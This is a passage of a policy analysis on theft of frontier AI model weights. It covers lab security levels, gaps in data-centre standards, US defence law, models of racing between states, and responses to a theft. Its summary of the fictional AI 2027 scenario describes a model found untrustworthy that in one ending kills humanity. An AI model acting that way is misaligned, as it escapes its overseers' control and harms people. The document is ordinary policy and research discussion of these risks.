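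Anthropic has also looked into running its work on isolated networks. In May 2026 it said that, after early discussions, it doubted this would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company postponed a first analysis of costs and timelines from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements.

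By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated environments and run real workloads in them to see how much they reduced productivity. The update gives no figure for the reduction. Anthropic reports that it did not concentrate on comparable physical security, has begun putting some of the necessary controls into production, and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

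A recent incident gives some idea of how well Anthropic monitors access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on one of the company's risk reports, describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but a thief who reached them might need only hours to copy them.

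### What outsiders think

Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, but she presented this as her own estimate. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

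Her estimate is consistent with what Anthropic says about its own security. The company aims to stop non-state attackers but excludes some insiders from that goal. That puts it somewhere around SL3, two levels below what RAND thinks is needed to stop a top-priority state operation.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a more alarming assessment by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that reported on laboratory security in April 2025. Gladstone describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. It also says Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights and architectures. Arnold's article gives no independently verifiable evidence of this access, and China denies that its AI industry relies on stolen trade secrets.

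Both assessments are more than a year old. Companies have improved their defences since then, but AI has also become much better at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. No newer estimate of this kind appears to have replaced Thiergart's.

### What data-centre standards miss

A company can pass every common security audit and still leave its weights exposed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared widely used standards with the way a frontier training centre works. It covered the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework and two catalogues of security controls (SP 800-53 and SP 800-171) from the US standards agency NIST, as well as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls.

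The think tank found that none of these standards was designed for AI training. It identified six gaps:

- **Internal traffic.** Standards concentrate on data entering and leaving a building. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between chips, where there may be no point at which to inspect it.
- **Management systems.** Small controllers let staff restart servers and update their built-in software remotely. An attacker who takes over this system can spread through the whole cluster.
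- **Hardware suppliers.** Few companies make the specialised chips and network cards, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** Standards say too little about controlling access to these saved copies of the model or keeping anyone from altering them.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
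- **Physical security.** Outside classified settings, standards rarely ask for enough protection against stray electronic emissions.

A 90-day training run that saved a checkpoint every hour would produce 2,160 copies of the model at different stages of training if nobody deleted any. A standard that requires a company to protect "critical data" would cover these copies only if the company had classified them as critical.

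The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators take NIST's strictest set of controls as a base and write a supplement for AI. Until a dedicated standard exists, it recommends that they protect checkpoint storage and management networks as strictly as their most sensitive systems, and prepare for AI-specific incidents such as the theft of weights.

The study compared documents and did not inspect data centres, so a laboratory may already have filled some of these gaps with its own measures. It also covered only single-owner centres that train models. Centres that run models for customers have more connections to the outside world, which creates further problems.

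US classified systems take many of their security rules from the same NIST catalogue and add stricter ones for secret information. They are probably better protected than company clusters against eavesdropping and outside access. But if their rules do not treat weights and checkpoints as special assets, these systems will share some of the other gaps, particularly where armed forces create new checkpoints by fine-tuning models. This is an inference, since the study did not examine classified networks.

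### What US defence law requires

Three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with AI security.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on threats to its own systems. The policy must address threats such as copying a model through its answers, tampering with it, or hiding harmful code in a model file so that it runs when someone opens the file. The section also required the Pentagon to review its practices and report the gaps to Congress by 31 August 2026.

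AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) shows that the Pentagon must write a security framework and make it binding on suppliers through its contracts. The section applies to any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with its weights, source code, training data and development methods, so it covers algorithmic insights as well as weights. For the most capable systems, suppliers would need protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its classified and most sensitive military networks.

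Under the law, the Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against how much they would slow AI development. This could lead it to soften them if its officials give priority to speed. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's AI strategy ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and that the Pentagon has a "Barrier Removal Board" to clear away obstacles. It adds that cybersecurity is one area of AI safety where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree.

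Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. CMMC, an earlier security scheme for defence suppliers, began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final in autumn 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would arrive in late 2031, after several more generations of models.

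Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Kraus says the agency's AI Security Center is responsible for this work. Guidance could reach developers sooner than contract rules, but developers would be free to ignore it.

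The deadlines in sections 1512 and 1513 have passed. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish its policy, report or status update, so the public may not learn whether the Pentagon delivered them. The law is better evidence of what Congress thought was missing in December 2025 than of how well the Pentagon protects its models now.

The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers they run on. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it could help secure a commercial model that an army also uses, but not the army's own version.

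### A bill on reporting stolen weights

Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, defence suppliers would not have to wait for the Pentagon's framework before reporting a theft. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the current term ends in January 2027.

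Any company that supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempted theft, a foreign adversary's attempt to obtain sensitive information or intellectual property, a compromised supplier, and poisoned training data. The company would have seven days to report other serious vulnerabilities. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell the armed services committees, so Congress would normally hear of a theft within ten days of its discovery.

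The duty would cover any model that the supplier develops or hosts, including the company's own copy, which is easier to reach than the military version. Existing contracts would gain the same clause within 90 days. A policy proposal from the same month, Anthropic (2026), also counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident.

The bill has two weaknesses as a defence against theft. It covers only general-purpose and other large models that the Pentagon designates, so the maker of a small drone model would probably not have to report a theft. The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the theft. Google took more than 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, and a reporting rule would not have made the company look sooner.

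### What stronger security costs

The main drawback of security measures is slower research. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret US government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable. If security measures slow a developer's progress by 10 percent, it loses about 1.2 months of progress every year. By the earlier calculation, keeping all algorithmic improvements secret for six months gives a lead of about 2.4 months. That lead does not grow from year to year, so the slowdown would cancel it out after two years.

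This comparison leaves out the value of protecting weights, which could be much greater. It also assumes that the measures slow everyone's work, which applies more to rules that protect ideas than to rules that protect weights.

Strict vetting would also make it harder to hire and keep staff. Thiergart says a large share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and that companies could not replace them. She considers government security clearances too slow for AI companies, and doubts that leading engineers would agree to live beside a remote data centre. Some foreign researchers driven away by vetting might take what they know to a rival state's laboratories.

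Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance, but said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. An outside reviewer must see the full report if the company's models can automate AI research and the public version omits important facts. Otherwise, outside review is largely up to Anthropic and the trust that helps oversee it.

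Thiergart expects companies to need the government's help to reach SL5, for example in testing their defences. But a company that relies on the government to vet its staff or approve its buildings gives officials a way to put pressure on it. The two sides can disagree seriously, as the Pentagon and Anthropic have over surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that officials have used security requirements as leverage, but the risk gives companies a reason to hesitate before accepting help.

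### Prepare now or wait?

The case for acting now is that some protections take longer to build than the models they protect. Arnold argues that secure chips, data centres and supply chains take years, while AI capabilities advance in months. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks support his point, because a company will be too late if it starts building such a network only once it has a model that a state would make it a top priority to steal.

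Companies may also spend too little on security if left to themselves. Let *C* be the cost of being ready a year earlier, *p* the chance that a model worth stealing exists during that year, *s* the amount by which better security lowers the chance of theft, and *L* the loss from a theft. Early preparation pays for itself if

$$p \times s \times L > C$$

Suppose preparing early costs $300 million and cuts the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. If a theft would cost the country $10 billion, preparing early is worthwhile when *p* is above 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company only $1 billion, the company would break even only if such a model were certain to exist (*p* = 100 percent). This difference between the country's loss and the company's is an argument for public funding. Arnold describes government spending on laboratory security as a co-investment, and Thiergart suggests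 rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

People who favour light regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property. Companies also have practical reasons to wait. The only draft standard for SL5 leaves basic matters undecided, such as how fast data may leave the building, so a company that builds today could build the wrong thing. Rivals can already download open models that trail the best closed ones by months, which limits what they would gain from a theft. Anthropic decided in May that fixing ordinary weaknesses would improve safety more than its work on isolated networks.

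A developer can time each security measure separately. It can order secure chips and design shielded buildings years before it needs them without slowing its researchers, though some of that work will be wasted if the requirements change. Strict compartments, which limit who may talk to whom, slow research from the first day, but a company can introduce them in months. Long lead times are therefore a strong reason to start early on buildings and hardware, but a much weaker reason to introduce strict compartments early. They are also no reason to delay the ordinary fixes, which are useful against every grade of attacker.

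## How does a theft change a race between states?

Suppose two states improve their AI at the same pace and one is six months behind the other. It then copies the leader's newest weights. Its best model is now as good as the leader's, so the gap falls to zero. But the leader keeps working, and a month later it is one month ahead again. After six months the rival's own researchers have built a model as good as the stolen one, and the rival is six months behind, as it would have been without the theft. If the original lead was *L* months, the gap *t* months after the theft is

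$$\text{gap} = \min(t, L)$$

A rival that starts six months behind and steals the newest weights is, on average, three months behind over the next six months instead of six. It gains less if it needs a month or two to get the model running. A shortage of chips would also limit how many of its soldiers and analysts can use the model. The rival gains more if it can steal repeatedly. If it took the newest weights every three months, it would never be more than three months behind.

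### When the theft speeds up research

The rival's gain lasts longer if it learns from the stolen model. Suppose its own models are six months behind, and its researchers work 50 percent faster until those models match the stolen one, because they can distil it and study its design. They then make six months of progress in four months. The leader advances by four months in that time, so its lead settles at four months instead of six.

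Stealing a model that automates AI research could have a larger effect. The Cipher Brief argues that such a theft could help China reach lasting parity with the United States. The table shows how much the effect depends on chips, with progress measured in months of ordinary research. In this example, which uses invented speeds, the leader's newest model triples the leader's pace.

| Situation | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Gap after six months |
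|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Theft, rival learns nothing | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Theft, rival learns from the model | 1 | 1.5, then 1 | 4 |
| Model automates research, no theft | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Model automates research, theft, equal chips | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Model automates research, theft, few chips | 3 | 1.5 | 15 |

In this example, stealing a model that automates research saves a well-equipped rival 12 months of ordinary progress, but saves a rival with few chips only three months. The leader's next model might speed up the leader's research even more, and a thief that could not improve its stolen copy would then start to fall behind again.

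### Trading safety for speed

A smaller lead may also change how both sides behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model of this. In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

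A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will not try to overtake as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

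$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25 percent risk of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 percent.

The outcome also depends on what the teams know. These are the risks of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

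| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, whereas if they also know each other's, the danger comes from close races. Which of these two cases is worse depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters.

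Lower enmity always reduces the risk, while more teams usually increase it. In the first row, a third team would raise the risk from 42 to 53 percent when all capabilities are known. This matters if a theft lets a state join the race that could not otherwise compete.

### What later models add

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

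$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance wins. A state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, but 98 percent when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because the same small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

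Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. The researchers assume that if espionage made secrets impossible, every state would know the others' capabilities. They find that this would be more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In one example they plot, the threshold is *m* = 6, but nobody knows the value of *m* for military AI.

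Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. States take less care in these races because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while others share the benefit. This fits theft well, since a state that steals a dangerous model and runs it can cause an accident even if it loses the race.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a less gloomy conclusion about close races in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, states learn over time how to use a technology more safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so catching up raises the shared risk. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on an unsafe version because it expects to lose otherwise, and catching up makes it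 more careful.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the side that is behind acts more recklessly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A simplified game is weak evidence about how governments behave, because governments have advisers, armies and much more to lose than the participants did.

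A lagging state that catches up through theft may not become as careful as one that catches up through its own research, because it hasn't learned along the way how its models fail. It might stop feeling desperate and still not know how to use the stolen model safely.

### A theft that only one side knows about

The models account for how a theft narrows the gap between rivals and improves knowledge of a rival. But they mostly assume that both sides are equally informed, while a thief knows about the theft and its victim may not.

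Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a theft that goes unnoticed, but their payoffs can be used to work out its effects. In the earlier example, enmity is 0.8 and the theft cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.2. If the victim does not notice the theft, it keeps its safety level at 0.75. A thief that knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.55, and winning this way is worth far more to it than the 0.15 it would get by letting the victim win.

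| What happened | Lead the victim believes it has | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Theft the victim does not notice | 0.6 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Theft the victim knows about | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| No theft, but the victim believes there was one | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

In this example, a mistaken belief that a theft has happened is as dangerous as a theft both sides know about, and more dangerous than a secret one. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the reason applies more generally. The leading state decides how cautious to be based on the lead it thinks it has, so it becomes less cautious when it believes a theft has shrunk that lead, even if no theft has happened.

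Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four.

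The models leave out other things that matter in a theft. They treat each side's capability as either fixed or growing at a steady average rate, so a stolen AI model cannot speed up the thief's research. They also leave out chip shortages and the victim's ability to punish the thief.

### Lost caution or a useful balance?

People who want to protect the leader's advantage argue that a lead gives the leading state time to be careful. A state six months ahead could spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be first. After a theft, any pause would let the rival pull ahead. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes this argument and describes a healthy American lead as a margin for getting safety right.

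However, a leader may use its lead to seek a decisive advantage rather than to be cautious. It may also have less time than it seems. If the second-best company in the same country is two months behind, the leading company has only two months to spare, however far behind the foreign rival is. A foreign theft would then reduce the leader's caution by less than the six-month figure suggests.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The article argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If that is right, racing for a lead reduces safety even before anyone steals the technology.

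On the opposite view, a theft could make both sides safer by ending a monopoly. Theodore Hall gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union partly for this reason. Neither superpower used nuclear weapons after both had them, and a modern leaker might hope that two states with equally good AI would restrain each other in the same way. Equality could also make a weaker state less tempted to attack before its rival became too strong.

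The nuclear record is mixed. The end of the American monopoly at first sped up the race. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The two countries avoided a direct war, but historians cannot say how much this was because the Soviet Union got the bomb when it did instead of a few years later.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is even weaker. Once each side could destroy the other, a somewhat better bomb made little difference. But stolen weights go out of date, so a balance based on a single theft might last only months. If the stolen model can speed up research, equality could also give both sides a reason to hurry.

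### Fear of theft

The possibility of theft can affect a race even if no theft occurs. A leader that expects a rival to steal its newest weights has less reason to pay for them. Suppose the leader sees a 50 percent chance that a rival will steal its model on the first day and learn nothing from it. Over the next half year, the leader would average a six-month lead without a theft and a three-month lead with one. Its expected lead is therefore 4.5 months, a quarter less than without the risk of theft. That loss alone seems unlikely to make a state give up, and the state might instead spend more to finish its next model sooner.

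Secrecy is a more likely response. Arnold wants the US government to create a classification system that treats the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. This would make them harder to steal. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing already tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

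Secrecy can also cause a rival to overestimate the leader and race harder. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Secrecy can instead prevent a race when nobody suspects how far a programme has come. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 without setting off a race with its rivals.

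Secrecy also undermines agreements to go slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. States would face the same problem if one might secretly hold the other's newest model.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

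The most detailed account of how a theft might change a race is fictional. In *AI 2027* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagine a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, a model that has helped the company improve its algorithms about three times as fast.

The scenario's separate security forecast uses RAND's security levels and predicts that, at the time of the theft, the leading company will fall short of the levels meant to stop attacks by states. The hackers use an insider's credentials to get administrator access, then copy the weights in 25 pieces from different servers so that no single transfer is large enough to raise an immediate alarm.

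An AI system that monitors network traffic soon detects the transfers, and the company tells the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to an isolated, heavily guarded site. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. DeepCent uses the stolen model to speed up its own research.

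Months later, OpenBrain finds signs that a more advanced model cannot be trusted. DeepCent is only about two months behind, and people who want to keep using the model argue that a pause would give China the lead. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps using the model and AI eventually kills humanity, while in the other OpenBrain slows down.

The scenario is a forecast, not evidence that a theft would have these effects. It illustrates how a theft could take away time that a leader later needs. It depends on several guesses, and the quick discovery of the theft is one of the less certain. If OpenBrain had taken as long to discover the theft as Google took to discover Linwei Ding's uploads, the United States would not have retaliated in February or tightened security so soon, and China might have gone on to steal later models.

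### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects before either gets too far ahead. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, so no state would try.

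A rival could start by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. It could then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in roughly this situation because large AI projects are hard to protect. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities and consider ways to inspect each other's projects.

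Under this plan, each side needs spies to know how far the other has got, and stealing the weights would reveal this better than almost anything else. A state that caught up through theft would also have less reason to sabotage its rival. But the victim could not undo the theft by sabotage, because the thief could keep copies of the weights in many places. The victim could only damage the chips that run the model or the thief's work on the next one.

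RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed it. The state cannot be sure that the strike will work or that the conflict will stop there.

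Arnold also argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state can count a rival's data centres but may miss a better algorithm. It could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect intelligence or exact red lines.

Nuclear deterrence also involved guesswork, but theft makes the guesswork harder. If a state can gain six months of progress overnight by copying a file, satellite pictures of its data centres will not show how close it is to the leader.

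### What the victim can do

A victim that suspects a theft has to decide whether it is confident enough to act. Let *p* be the probability that the theft happened and that the suspect did it, *B* the benefit of a justified response and *H* the harm of a mistaken one. Responding is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

Changing passwords and closing a suspicious network link might do four times as much good if a theft has occurred as harm if it hasn't, so a 20 percent suspicion is enough to justify these steps. If a mistaken act of sabotage would do nine times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the victim should be more than 90 percent sure that sabotage is justified before attempting it.

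Suspicion often starts when a rival improves unexpectedly quickly, but that is weak evidence. If the victim thought a theft 10 percent likely, and such an improvement is three times as likely with a theft as without one, the probability rises only to 25 percent. Even seeing the stolen model in use may not confirm the theft. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a largely autonomous AI attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. The Israeli security firm that investigated it could not tell which model the hackers had used.

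Publicly naming the thief takes little effort, warns other possible victims and can embarrass the state responsible. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) states that the US government usually works out who was behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. Publishing the proof can reveal how investigators found it, and the accused state can still deny the theft. A victim that is unsure who did it risks accusing the wrong state and being believed less next time.

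Exposure can also come very late. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools. Lee reports that the contractor group that built them had been working since May 2018, for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. China has long denied American accusations of state hacking. The seizure disrupted the tools but could not recover what hackers had already copied. If a theft of weights took that long to expose, a six-month gain from it would be over long before then.

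**Sanctions.** Sanctions cannot undo a theft either, but they can make the next one less attractive. A thief that weighs only the money will be deterred if the punishment *S*, multiplied by the chance *q* of receiving it, exceeds the gain *G*:

$$S > \frac{G}{q}$$

If only one theft in five leads to sanctions, the sanctions must do the thief more than five times as much harm as the model is worth to it in order to deter theft. That would be hard to achieve when the thief is a state that considers the model vital to its security. Sanctions can also come too slowly, as when the United States sanctioned Linwei Ding's company more than four years after his first uploads.

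The United States has not said what it would do if a state stole a model's weights. Drawing on the views of experts they consulted, Gekker and colleagues list a deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. They want a detailed, mostly secret internal plan and a shorter public warning that leaves some doubt about the exact response. They also see a risk that declaring which AI systems are vital would show rivals what to steal.

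Uncertainty about the theft is less of a problem for sanctions than for sabotage, because the victim can lift sanctions if it turns out to be wrong. It can also sanction a few companies first and add more as evidence accumulates. But if the victim waits for proof that would satisfy a court, the thief may conclude that it can act without consequences.

**Sabotage.** A victim could attack the data centres where the thief runs the stolen model or trains its successor. Of the five responses, only this one could directly slow the thief's research, which matters most if the stolen model automates that research. Being wrong about the theft is also most harmful here, because the victim would have attacked a state that did nothing and that may retaliate. Even a justified attack can look unprovoked to the rest of the world if the victim cannot publish its evidence. A covert attack avoids some of these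 problems, but it won't deter anyone who doesn't know who carried it out.

A state that believes a theft has erased its lead can deploy its own models sooner or skip some of the testing on the next one. It needs neither proof nor anyone's agreement, so it can act on the slightest suspicion, which makes overreaction likely. In the earlier table, a leader that wrongly believed its weights had been stolen cut safety as much as one that had really lost them.

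Armed forces can deploy a model faster without testing it less. They could speed up staff training or connect a finished model to more of their systems, which would help them get more from a model the thief also has. They would lose little by doing this if the suspected theft turned out not to have happened.

The two sides could negotiate limits on the most dangerous uses of an AI system that both now have. Stafford and Trager studied a related bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the agency that helps states use nuclear energy and checks that they do not build weapons with it. In their model, the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can go back to racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

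When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A theft could therefore make the bargain easier or harder to reach. It might bring a distant laggard close enough for the leader to take it seriously, or bring a nearby laggard so close that the laggard prefers to race. The laggard also gets something the leader might have offered in a deal, without giving anything in return.

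Stafford and Trager found that such a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, so the victim does not need to know everything the other side is doing. Talks are still awkward when the victim is unsure about the theft, because a thief that offers to limit its use of a stolen model admits that it has one. The two states could avoid this problem by agreeing limits on any model above a certain ability, whoever built it. Neither would then have to say where its own model came from.
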